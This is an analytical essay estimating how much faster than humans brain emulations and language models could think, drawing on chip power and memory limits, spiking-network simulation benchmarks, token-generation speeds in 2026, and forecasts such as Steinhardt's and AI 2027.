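Running a mind at a million times human speed takes 10²¹ FLOP/s if it needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at human speed, or 10²⁴ if it needs 10¹⁸. The table converts both figures into numbers of chips, using peak rates for 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The newer B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and draws about 1,000 watts.

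| FLOP/s needed at human speed | FLOP/s at a million times | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 10²¹ | 1 million, drawing 700 megawatts | 440,000, drawing 440 megawatts |
| 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ | 1 billion, drawing 700 gigawatts | 440 million, drawing 440 gigawatts |

Cooling, networking and the other server parts roughly double the power. A B200 machine for 10²¹ FLOP/s would then use about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, which the biggest data centre projects could supply. The machine for 10²⁴ FLOP/s would use nearly twice as much electricity as the United States.

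Better chips would reduce the power needed, but perhaps not by much. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy for the current type of transistor at about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation. A B200 uses about 440 femtojoules at 16-bit precision, so energy use per operation could fall only by a factor of four or five. At the minimum, the two machines' chips would draw 100 megawatts and 100 gigawatts.

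Memory or data transfer is often the limiting resource, rather than arithmetic as assumed above. Carlsmith sets both aside. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) estimates in *More than MACs* that the synapses of a human brain store 59 to 590 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, so holding that much would take about 740 to 7,400 chips, even if one chip could do all the arithmetic.

Those chips would have up to 7,400 times the arithmetic speed they needed, but they couldn't read their memories fast enough to use it. An H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole main memory once. If the program read every synapse in every 1-millisecond step, it would run 24 times slower than the brain. If it read a synapse only when a spike arrived, at Olin-Ammentorp's average of 0.7 spikes per second, it could run about 60 times faster than the brain, as long as scattered reads were as fast as sequential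 ones. Spreading the mind over more chips leaves each chip with less to read. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak FLOP/s has tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of only 1.6.

At that speed, signal delay also limits the million-chip machine to about 1.5 metres across, which is too small to hold a million H100s.

### Why the brain is slow

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and hardware, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is slow because speed costs energy. Electronic switches at the brain's very low voltages could still run at megahertz frequencies, a thousand times faster than neurons fire. But Cannell estimates that the brain already uses perhaps only ten times the physical minimum of energy for each operation. A faster brain would therefore need proportionally more power. Cannell's figures are 10 watts at the brain's speed of 1 kilohertz,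 10 kilowatts at a megahertz and 10 megawatts at a gigahertz.

With 20 watts or less, a designer can build a huge memory that runs slowly or a small one that runs fast. Cannell thinks the huge, slow one is better, because a mind that learns has to store much of what it experiences. The brain also saves energy by storing each synapse's strength at the synapse, so only spikes have to travel long distances. A GPU has to fetch the strengths from memory chips about 3 centimetres away. Cannell calculates that moving 10¹⁵ bits that far takes about 3 kilojoules, so moving them 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts.

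This is a good explanation of why evolution produced slow brains. But machines can be faster because they can draw far more than 20 watts, as critics of the argument point out. If power rises in proportion to speed, a digital mind that uses 10 watts at human speed would need 10 megawatts, a small part of a large data centre's supply, to run a million times faster. Each subjective year would still take 88 kilowatt-hours, whether it lasted a year on the clock or 32 seconds.

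The 10-megawatt figure assumes hardware as efficient as the brain, but most of today's chips are less efficient. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as Carlsmith estimates, an H100 draws 700 watts to match it, compared with Cannell's figure of 10 watts for the brain. A million-fold speedup would then take 700 megawatts. Olin-Ammentorp finds a smaller gap by counting synaptic operations. The brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion of these per second per watt, and most of the 170 AI chips in a survey fall below 3.5 trillion.

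Heat is a more serious constraint than the power bill. Cannell calculates that a brain-sized machine using 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the sun. That holds only if the machine loses heat by radiation alone, and engineers cool chips with air or liquid. An H100 sheds 700 watts through 8 square centimetres, which is nearly a million watts per square metre. With the surface area Cannell gives the brain, 0.01 square metres, the machine would reach that heat density at about 1,000 times the brain's normal speed. That area looks too low, since a sphere with the brain's volume has a surface of about 0.055 square metres, which would allow roughly 5,000 times normal speed.

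A faster machine uses more power, so it needs a larger chip area to shed the heat. At an H100's power density, a machine drawing 10 megawatts needs at least 10 square metres of chip, a sheet more than 3 metres on a side. Signals crossing that sheet at half the speed of light would limit the speed ratio to a little under half a million. Even with brain-like efficiency, then, cooling and signal delay keep the ratio for a flat machine somewhat below a million.

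Cannell also concludes that a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. A critic objects that this condition assumes away any advantage from faster hardware. The remaining claim is that the brain's design gets so much done in each step that a rival design would struggle to use fewer steps.

### What power density shows

An argument about power, based on a rough calculation, persuaded one critic in the forum debate. The brain gives off about 10 watts from 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the chip is a millimetre thick. Chip designers usually use higher power density to raise the clock rate, so the difference suggests how much faster a machine could run the brain's computations. The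 forum member who made the argument puts the speedup at about 10,000, and doesn't think it's a coincidence that Yudkowsky and Soares got the same figure from clock rates.

The numbers above actually give 100,000. They also depend on the assumed thickness of the chip and leave out the cooling equipment. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts and fills about 150 litres, so its power density is only about seven times the brain's. Because the result depends so much on which volume is chosen, the match with Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate is weak evidence.

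A high power density also allows high speed only if the machine uses its energy about as well as the brain does. If a chip needs 70 times as much power for the same work, as in the comparison between the H100 and Cannell's brain, 100,000 shrinks to about 1,400. Total power gives a clearer limit:

highest speed ratio = power available ÷ power needed at human speed

If a mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run at human speed, and supplying that takes 700 watts, then 100 megawatts of chips could run it about 140,000 times faster than a human. If it needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the same power allows a ratio of only about 140. Power density matters mainly because it determines how compact the machine can be, and therefore how long signals take to cross it.

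### What speed costs

Hanson, an economist, expects that doubling an emulation's speed would take about twice the hardware, because the brain works in parallel and each processor could handle half as many neurons. *Scales* defines the **top cheap speed** as the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed. A subjective year therefore costs about the same at any speed up to this limit, and more at higher speeds.

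In the Amdahl example, the highest speed that doesn't require much more hardware per subjective hour is around 1,000 times human speed, where each subjective hour needs 10% more hardware than at human speed. Energy can also limit speed. A chip usually needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock rate, and its power use rises in proportion to the clock rate times the square of the voltage. Raising both by 20% therefore increases speed by 20% and power use by 73%.

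In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects the cost of running an emulation to stay proportional to its speed up to at least a million times human speed. Hanson bases this figure on the cycle time of the amplifier circuit, which no computer can match. The book also suggests that emulations could save energy with reversible hardware, which avoids erasing information and so can use less energy than Landauer's minimum. Such hardware is still experimental. Hanson's estimate of a typical speed, 1,000 times human, is much easier to defend than the million-fold figure.

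There is also a slowest speed worth paying for. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains Hanson's reasoning with two emulations, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, so she needs twice the computing hardware, but both need the same memory to store their minds. Slowing down saves money until memory becomes the main cost. The slowest worthwhile speed is roughly where the two costs are equal:

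slowest worthwhile speed ratio = cost of memory ÷ cost of computing at human speed

In *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson gives a range of speeds from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁶, with a middle estimate of 10⁻¹⁰. A mind that had run since the beginning of the universe would have experienced a little over a year at the middle speed and about 14,000 years at the top speed, although Grace writes a thousand for the latter.

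These speeds assume that computing costs vastly more than memory, but whether it does depends on how much computing a mind needs. Suppose 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs $25,000 and storage costs $20 per terabyte. Storing Olin-Ammentorp's 59 to 590 terabytes then costs about $1,200 to $12,000. If Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, the slowest worthwhile speed is between a twentieth and a half of human speed, so slowing down would save very little. If a mind needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the slowest worthwhile speed falls to between 1/20,000 and 1/2,000 of human speed. A mind would have to need at least 5 × 10²³ FLOP/s for that speed to fall to Hanson's middle estimate at these prices. That is hundreds of times the level that Carlsmith thinks is unlikely to be necessary.

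## Checking the estimate against brain simulations

The cycle counts, delays and power figures so far mostly describe machines that nobody has built, but neuroscientists already run networks of spiking neurons on real machines and time them. They usually report the **real-time factor**, the wall-clock time a simulation takes divided by the biological time it covers. A factor of 0.05 means the machine simulates one second of brain activity in 0.05 seconds, a processing speed ratio of 20.

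### One square millimetre of cortex

Most of these timings come from simulations of the same network. In 2014 Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, based on data from rats and cats. It has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, so each neuron receives input through about 3,900 synapses on average. The neurons are very simple. Each has a single voltage that leaks away over time and triggers a spike when it reaches a threshold.

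A less accurate simulation can take less computation, so a fast simulation is only useful if it is also accurate. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work on this benchmark and recommends testing accuracy by simulating 15 minutes of activity and calculating how often each neuron fires, how irregular the gaps between its spikes are, and how strongly pairs of neurons fire together. The distributions of these measures should match those from a reference simulation.

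The test is statistical, so a simulation can pass it without getting individual connections right. Senk and colleagues mention a study that replaced the varied strengths of the synapses with their average and found the same correlations. A statistical match is good enough for studying how cortex behaves in general, but an emulation of a particular person would need a much stricter test, because the strengths of individual synapses probably hold much of what the person has learned.

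The benchmark also shows how short the time step has to be. SpiNNaker, a machine built at the University of Manchester to simulate neurons, was designed for steps of 1 millisecond, the length suggested earlier as a starting point for an emulation. But the researchers who first ran the model on it found that accurate results required steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and with those steps they had to run the machine 20 times slower than real time.

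### Progress since 2018

Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues set the current record in October 2026, using four chips that Graphcore designed for machine learning (*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, 2026). The earlier figures in the table come from Senk and colleagues' review. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, and a synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

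| Year | Hardware | Speed compared with real time | Energy per synaptic event (nanojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 20 times slower | 4,400 |
| 2018 | 12 computers with ordinary processors | 2.5 times slower | 9,900 |
| 2018 | One GPU | 1.8 times slower | 470 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker | the same | 600 |
| 2022 | Two computers with ordinary processors | 1.9 times faster | 480 |
| 2022 | 345 FPGAs | 4 times faster | 284 |
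| 2023 | One GPU | 3.7 times faster | 74 |
| 2023 | 35 FPGAs | 20 times faster | 48 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 22.7 times faster | 13 |

Some of this progress came from newer chips and some from better software. SpiNNaker became 20 times faster in a year on the same type of chip, mainly because programmers found a better way to divide the work among its processors. Smaller systems have also passed real time. Al Hafiz and Podobas (*NeuroRing*, April 2026) ran the full benchmark 1.2 times faster than real time on two FPGAs.

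Energy use fell by a factor of several hundred, although the figures are not strictly comparable. The 2026 figure covers only the chips, while the 2023 FPGA figure includes memory and other parts on the boards. According to Senk and colleagues, the brain uses 19 to 760 femtojoules per synaptic event. The Graphcore chips still use at least 17,000 times as much.

At 13 nanojoules per synaptic event, a network with 100 trillion synapses, each receiving one spike per second, would need 1.3 megawatts to run at human speed. That is nearly 2,000 times the 700 watts that an H100 draws to supply Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Most of the work in these simulations is getting spikes to the right synapses rather than doing arithmetic.

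### Why eight chips were slower than four

Schöfmann and colleagues also ran the benchmark on eight Graphcore chips, and the speed dropped from 22.7 times real time to at most 15.6. Amdahl's law predicts that extra processors will eventually stop helping, but not that they will slow the simulation down, because it leaves out the time processors spend communicating.

Each Graphcore chip has 1,472 small processors, or cores, and each core has its own memory. Four chips are just enough to hold the model, with about 13 neurons per core. For every 0.1-millisecond step, the machine goes through four stages:

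1. Each core updates the voltages of its neurons and notes which ones fired.
2. Groups of cores gather their spikes into lists.
3. The machine sends the lists to the cores that hold the receiving synapses.
4. Those cores look up the synapses and add their strengths to the input of the target neurons.

The first stage takes the least time, so halving the number of neurons per core saves little. With eight chips, more of the spikes have to travel between chips, and the cores have to wait for them before starting the next step. This extra communication takes more time than the extra cores save.

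The cores also wait for each other, because no thread (a sequence of instructions that a core runs) can start the next step until the busiest thread has finished. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that in the fastest arrangement, each thread handles 2.7 active synapses per step on average, while the busiest handles about 18.

### The measured cost of a step

At 22.7 times real time, a step of 0.1 milliseconds takes 4.4 microseconds. The chip's clock runs at 1.85 gigahertz, so we can work out how many cycles that is:

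4.4 microseconds × 1.85 billion cycles per second ≈ 8,150 cycles

A fair comparison of this figure with other estimates uses the same length of brain time. Hanson's guess of 10,000 cycles is close in size, but it covers 20 milliseconds of brain activity, which is 200 of these steps. Yudkowsky and Soares allow 1,000 cycles for 10 milliseconds, or 100 steps.

| Estimate | Brain time covered | Cycles assumed | Cycles measured on the Graphcore chips | Measured ÷ assumed |
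|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 10 milliseconds | 1,000 | 815,000 | 815 |
| Hanson | 20 milliseconds | 10,000 | 1.6 million | 163 |

The best digital simulation takes hundreds of times as many cycles as these estimates assume, even though its neurons are about as simple as possible.

The measured figure is elapsed time, though, and a better design could need far fewer cycles. Each Graphcore core rotates through six threads, so a thread can execute only about 1,360 instructions in 8,150 cycles, and it spends many of those finding synapses or waiting. A chip with a separate multiplier for every synapse would need about 104 cycles to combine a neuron's 3,900 inputs, by the same counting as before. If it finished each sum before starting the next step, it would run the benchmark about 1,800 times faster than real time at the same clock rate.

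Even this chip would fall short of Yudkowsky and Soares's ratio of 10,000, mainly because of the short time step. A ratio of 10,000 leaves 10 nanoseconds for each 0.1-millisecond step, or 18 cycles of the Graphcore clock. To reach that ratio, a digital machine would need to use longer steps or start adding up inputs before they are due.

Researchers in the field have a more modest target of 100 times real time, which leaves one microsecond per step. Senk and colleagues point out that sending a single message between computers takes about half a microsecond on a modern network and five microseconds on an older one. A leading GPU simulator has to start four small programs in every step, and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds on the machine they cite. That alone limits the simulator to about ten times real time. Senk and colleagues still think a ratio of 100 is plausible for specialised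 hardware made with newer manufacturing methods.

### Circuits that behave like neurons

BrainScaleS, hardware developed at Heidelberg University, is already much faster because it uses small analogue circuits instead of calculating in steps. The circuits' voltages rise and leak away according to the same kind of equation as a neuron's. A neuron's membrane takes 10 to 20 milliseconds to charge, but a circuit with much less capacitance can charge in one or two microseconds, so it goes through the same changes about 10,000 times faster.

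Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, ran a version of the cortical benchmark on the first BrainScaleS system, a silicon disc 20 centimetres across with about 200,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapse circuits. The network simulated more than a year of biological activity in 53 minutes, and its neurons still fired at about the same rates as at the start.

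The BrainScaleS disc is the best evidence that the digital record of 22.7 is not a physical limit. It uses manufacturing technology from 1999, yet it can run simple neurons at the speed Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

Schmidt and colleagues, however, had to cut the benchmark to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses to fit it on the disc. This left a tenth of the neurons and less than a hundredth of the synapses, or about 300 synapses per neuron, compared with 3,900 in the original. They made the remaining synapses stronger to compensate.

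Joining several neuron circuits together can give a neuron more connections. Schmidt and colleagues say that a joined neuron can have up to 14,000 synapses, but joining circuits leaves fewer neurons on the disc. If all 43 million synapse circuits were usable, they would be enough for about 11,000 neurons with natural connections. In practice, many of these circuits are unusable. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026) explains that some connections are lost because the hardware has no room for them, and others because the software fails to find a route.

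The newer BrainScaleS-2 runs about 1,000 times faster than biology. According to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022), one chip has 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapse circuits, or 256 per neuron. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full benchmark would need more than 2,000 of these chips.

Analogue circuits also can't pause for a late signal, because their voltages keep changing in the meantime. Matching the human brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 2.3 million of the older discs, which would cover a square roughly 270 metres on a side. A signal travelling at half the speed of light would take 1.8 microseconds to cross that square, but a machine running at 10,000 times human speed has only one microsecond to reproduce a 10-millisecond nerve delay. Engineers would therefore have to stack the discs or slow the circuits down.

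Setting up the hardware also takes time. Schmidt and colleagues needed about a minute to load the network. Changing its settings and running 10 seconds of biological time then took about 10 seconds in total, so a short experiment was no faster than real time. This overhead would matter little for a mind that ran for years, unless it had to exchange a lot of data with the outside world.

### Larger and more detailed networks

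The benchmark has about a millionth of the neurons in a human brain. Larger simulations exist, but most run slower than real time.

| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed compared with real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 77,000 | 300 million | 4 Graphcore chips | 22.7 times faster |
| Macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 times slower |
| Mouse cortex, detailed neurons | almost 10 million | 26 billion | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | up to 32 times slower |
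| Human brain, simple neurons | 86 billion | 48 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 times slower |

The macaque model comes from *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025). It simulates a square millimetre of each of 32 areas of the visual cortex, with one GPU per area. An earlier version of the same program ran the benchmark at close to real time on a single GPU. Each GPU in the macaque simulation held about two and a half times as many synapses as the benchmark, which is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold slowdown by itself. Golosio and colleagues say that in large networks of simple neurons, the main bottleneck is sending spikes between computers.

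The mouse simulation, by contrast, is slow because it models each neuron in detail. In November 2025, a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Dueweke (2025), writing for the institute, describes a model with 86 connected regions that tracks the flow of charged atoms and the voltage within each cell's branches. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, compared with one in the benchmark. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds, and that such detailed simulations are often thousands of times slower than real time.

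The macaque model has nearly as many synapses as the mouse cortex model, but it ran about twice as fast on 32 GPUs as the mouse model did on more than 145,000 of Fugaku's nodes (each a small computer). Although the machines are quite different, much of the gap must come from the mouse model's extra detail. If an emulation needs neurons like those in the mouse model, the benchmark greatly overstates how fast it could run on today's hardware.

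*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) simulated the whole human brain using simple neurons, with connections between regions based on brain scans. One second of activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired 7 times per second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. If this simulation were a mind, it would experience between 12 and 22 minutes per real day. The simulation had fewer connections than a real brain, with only 1,000 inputs per neuron in the cortex.

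The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, is an exception. Lu and colleagues list a 2019 simulation of a cat-sized cerebellum with a billion neurons that ran about 1.3 times faster than real time. It needed less computation than the other large simulations because it used time steps of 1 millisecond and neurons in the cerebellum have only about 85 synapses each.

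These figures don't show that bigger brains must run more slowly. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The simulation ran almost four times faster when they went from 4,608 nodes to 18,432. Each core still had more than 7,000 neurons to work on, compared with 13 in the Graphcore benchmark, so there was plenty of work left to divide among more cores. With enough hardware, a human-scale simulation could probably run much faster than today's, until communication limited its speed as it did with the eight Graphcore chips.

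Feng and colleagues also used the nerve delays, which averaged 76 steps, to send spikes while the processors were busy with other work. With this and a more selective way of sending spikes, the simulation ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did with standard methods.

The simulation also shows that speed estimates based on peak FLOP/s can be far too high. The nodes it ran on have a combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but it sustained only 2.4 × 10¹⁶, about 1% of that. Dividing the peak by the arithmetic the simulation needs would give a speed about 90 times too high.

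### Simulations that learn

Almost none of these networks can learn. Their synapses keep the same strength throughout the run, which makes the simulation faster and saves a lot of memory. Feng and colleagues developed a way to avoid storing synapses. Their program uses a random formula to regenerate the same synapses whenever a neuron fires. This works because the connections are random and never change, so the method would be useless for a mind with memories.

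Nobody knows how much learning would slow these simulations down. Senk and colleagues expect learning to make the benchmark slower than their figures, and say that even the best current programs can't handle it in larger models. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the mouse simulation also lacks neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave, and has only crude sensory input.

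BrainScaleS-2 is a partial exception. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024) describes how two small processors on each chip can read the state of the neurons and change the strength of the synapses while the network runs at about 1,000 times biological speed. But each chip has only 512 neuron circuits, not many more than the about 300 neurons in a roundworm.

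## Estimating the speed of language models

Unlike a brain simulation, a language model has nothing that corresponds to a firing neuron, and a pass through its layers doesn't represent any particular period of brain activity. The ratio of firing rate to clock rate therefore means little for a language model.

An estimate has to compare something that both people and language models do. The easiest thing to compare is how fast they produce words. One can also count the steps each takes in sequence, or time both on the same task. Each method gives a ratio of processing speeds, whether or not the model experiences anything.

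### What sets the delay between tokens

A language model usually adds one token per pass. It computes a probability for every possible next token and uses those probabilities to choose one. The passes have to run in sequence, so the serial depth of the computation grows with the length of the text.

In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil calculates how long a forward pass takes. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory and do a multiplication and an addition with each one. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An H100 reads at most 3.3 terabytes per second, so it would need 42 milliseconds to read all the weights if they fit in its memory. The arithmetic for one user takes only 0.14 milliseconds, so the chip can serve about 300 users each time it reads the weights, but each user still gets only 24 tokens per second.

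To speed up a single text, the operator can divide the weights among several chips, which read their shares at the same time. But the chips then have to combine their partial results after each multiplication, and a typical layer has four multiplications in sequence. In the simplest version of Erdil's model,

time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + size of weights ÷ (N × memory speed)

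where N is the number of chips. Adding chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the exchanges, because more chips take part in each one. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, which gives these results:

| H100s | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 ms | none | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |
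| 1,000 | 0.04 ms | 19.6 ms | 51 |

The speed peaks at 26 chips, and adding more makes the language model slower. (With 1,000 chips, an operator would organise the exchanges better than the formula assumes.) Erdil's full model also includes fixed delays of about 7 microseconds per exchange and 4 microseconds to start each multiplication. These delays lower the maximum speed to about 150 tokens per second, even with weights stored in half as many bits.

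With the number of chips that minimizes the time per token, doubling the memory speed shortens that time by about 20%, while halving the time chips take to exchange data shortens it by 37%. Larger models take longer per token, but the increase is less than proportional to their size. Erdil cites Google's results for its PaLM models, where the largest had 68 times as many weights as the smallest and took 8 times as long per token.

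Long texts also slow a model down, because it has to read stored data about every earlier token to produce each new one. When the text is 100,000 tokens long, Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, has to read 36 gigabytes of this data per new token. An H100 takes 11 milliseconds to read that much, and users can't share this reading the way they share the reading of the weights.

Cerebras, a chip company in California, avoids the slow reading of weights by making each chip from a whole silicon wafer and storing the weights on it. VentureBeat (2026) describes how the company runs Kimi K2.6, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Cerebras spreads the weights over about 20 machines, and each token passes through the machines in turn, using only 32 billion of the weights. Each crossing between wafers takes 5 microseconds, so the crossings add only about 0.1 milliseconds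 to a pass.

*Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) notes that Cerebras advertises about 2,000 times the memory speed of Nvidia's Rubin chip, but only up to 30 times the token speed of GPUs. This fits Erdil's conclusion that faster memory alone has a limited effect.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Most fast services also use **speculative decoding**. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, replaces that token and continues from there. The rule for accepting and rejecting tokens gives each possible text exactly the same probability as if the large model had generated it alone.

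The speedup from speculative decoding depends on how often the large model accepts a drafted token. Erdil finds typical acceptance rates of 70 to 90%. At 80%, each pass of the large model yields at most five tokens on average, however long the draft, because the first rejection ends the run of accepted tokens. Drafting also takes time, so Erdil expects the method to roughly halve the time per token.

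A system can do better by drafting several alternative continuations, but Pankratov and Alistarh (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, prove that the returns diminish quickly. If the large model can check P tokens at once, the expected number it gains per pass is at most

((μ + μ₂) ÷ μ²) × log P + a constant

where μ is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, and μ₂ is the average squared logarithm of those probabilities. Suppose μ is 1 and μ₂ is 2. Using the exact form of the bound, a machine that checks 60 tokens at once gains at most 12 per pass, and one that checks 6,000 gains at most 26. A hundred times the parallel capacity buys little more than twice the speed.

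The proof assumes that drafting takes no time, which favours speculative decoding. It also assumes that the model's uncertainty at each step is independent of the text so far. Pankratov and Alistarh admit that this is unrealistic for language, but their experiments with Llama models agree with the bound fairly well.

The bound applies only to systems that have to reproduce the output of a model that writes one token at a time. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blanks and fills in many positions on each pass, so it might finish a long passage in ten passes. Willison recorded Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion at 857 tokens per second in 2025. Because one pass can produce many tokens, the number of sequential steps can't be inferred from a token rate.

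### Speeds in 2026

The best-documented speed for a large model is from May, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. According to VentureBeat, this was 23 times the median speed of GPU-based providers and more than 65 times that of the slowest provider, which puts the median at about 43 tokens per second and the slowest below 15. The speed ratio of a single model can therefore vary 65-fold depending on who runs it.

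Leading models are also available at several speeds. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* lists its standard speed as 47 tokens per second, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI wants $500 a month for ChatGPT now* (2026) reports up to 300 in Ultrafast mode. That mode runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs (Harris, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, 2026).

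Smaller models are faster. Willison quotes an OpenAI employee's figure of over 1,200 tokens per second for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a reduced version of a coding model. Cerebras (2026) reports more than 4,400 tokens per second for GPT-OSS-120B on its new CS-4 machine. Both are much slower than the Taalas chip, which Willison puts at about 17,000.

| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second for one user |
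|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | not stated | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | Nvidia Blackwell | up to 300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Cerebras | up to 750 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras | 981 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras | over 1,200 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 |

Most of these are companies' own figures, and "up to" means users often get less. Larger models may soon catch up with the small ones. Xie and colleagues expect nearly 4,000 tokens per second from leading models on the CS-4. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) gives a more cautious range of 1,000 to somewhat over 2,000 tokens per second for models with several trillion weights.

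### How fast people use words

English text has about four tokens for every three words, so we can convert human word rates to token rates. The US National Center for Voice and Speech puts ordinary conversation at about 150 words per minute, or 3.3 tokens per second. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Marc Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and found that people silently read non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute.

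Thinking in words is harder to time. In *The Rate of Inner Speech* (1990), Rodney Korba had people solve problems silently, report the clipped phrases that had gone through their minds, and then expand these into full sentences. Their inner speech ran at more than 4,000 words per minute when measured by the full sentences. But most of those words never occurred to them while they were solving the problems, so the figure is better read as an upper estimate.

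Forecasters have chosen values in between. Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) uses 380 words per minute for human thought, and *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, uses about 10 tokens per second.

| Human baseline | Tokens per second | GPT-6 Astra, standard (47) | Kimi K2.6 (981) | Taalas chip (17,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast typing, 120 words per minute | 2.7 | 18 | 370 | 6,400 |
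| Conversation, 150 | 3.3 | 14 | 290 | 5,100 |
| Silent reading, 238 | 5.3 | 8.9 | 190 | 3,200 |
| Steinhardt's rate for thought, 380 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 120 | 2,000 |
| *AI 2027*'s rate for thought, 450 | 10 | 4.7 | 98 | 1,700 |
| Expanded inner speech, 4,000 | 89 | 0.5 | 11 | 190 |

Kimi K2.6 is about 300 times faster than a person talking and about 100 times faster than a person thinking at the rate given in *AI 2027*. The ratio varies by a factor of less than four across the ordinary baselines, from typing to thought. Using Korba's figure lowers it by another factor of nine.

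### Two forecasts of thinking speed

Steinhardt expected the leading model of 2030 to think about five times as fast as a person, with a range from half as fast to 20 times as fast. Five times human speed is 42 tokens per second on Steinhardt's baseline, and GPT-6 Astra exceeded that in 2026 at its standard speed.

Steinhardt added that paying five times as much per operation could raise the ratio to 125. The reasoning, from an earlier post that Erdil discusses, is that dividing a matrix multiplication among eight times as many chips can make it four times faster at twice the cost, so five times the cost should give 25 times the speed. This fails on GPUs because communication between chips soon cancels the gain, as Erdil's model shows. Kimi K2.6 nevertheless came close to 125 times human speed, or about 1,060 tokens per second, on Cerebras hardware.

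In *AI 2027*, an AI company has 200,000 copies of a model working at 30 times human speed in March 2027, and 300,000 copies of a better model working at about 50 times human speed by September. If a human works at 10 tokens per second, these speeds are 300 and about 500 tokens per second. GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode matches the March speed, and GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode exceeds the September speed.

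Running 300,000 copies at once is a separate matter of throughput. Xie and colleagues estimate that Cerebras machines drawing about a megawatt could serve a large model to 256 users with very long texts. At that rate, 300,000 copies would need about 1.2 gigawatts.

### From tokens to finished tasks

Nobody knows how much thinking goes into one token. Llama 3 70B does 320 matrix multiplications in sequence for each token, or about 75,000 per second at its peak of 235 tokens per second. A brain that takes 15 milliseconds per stage of visual processing completes about 67 stages per second. Measured by these steps, the model is about 1,100 times faster than a person, but measured by tokens, it is only 24 times faster than a person who thinks at 10 tokens per second. The higher ratio assumes that a matrix multiplication is equivalent to a stage of visual processing, and there is no good reason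 to think so.

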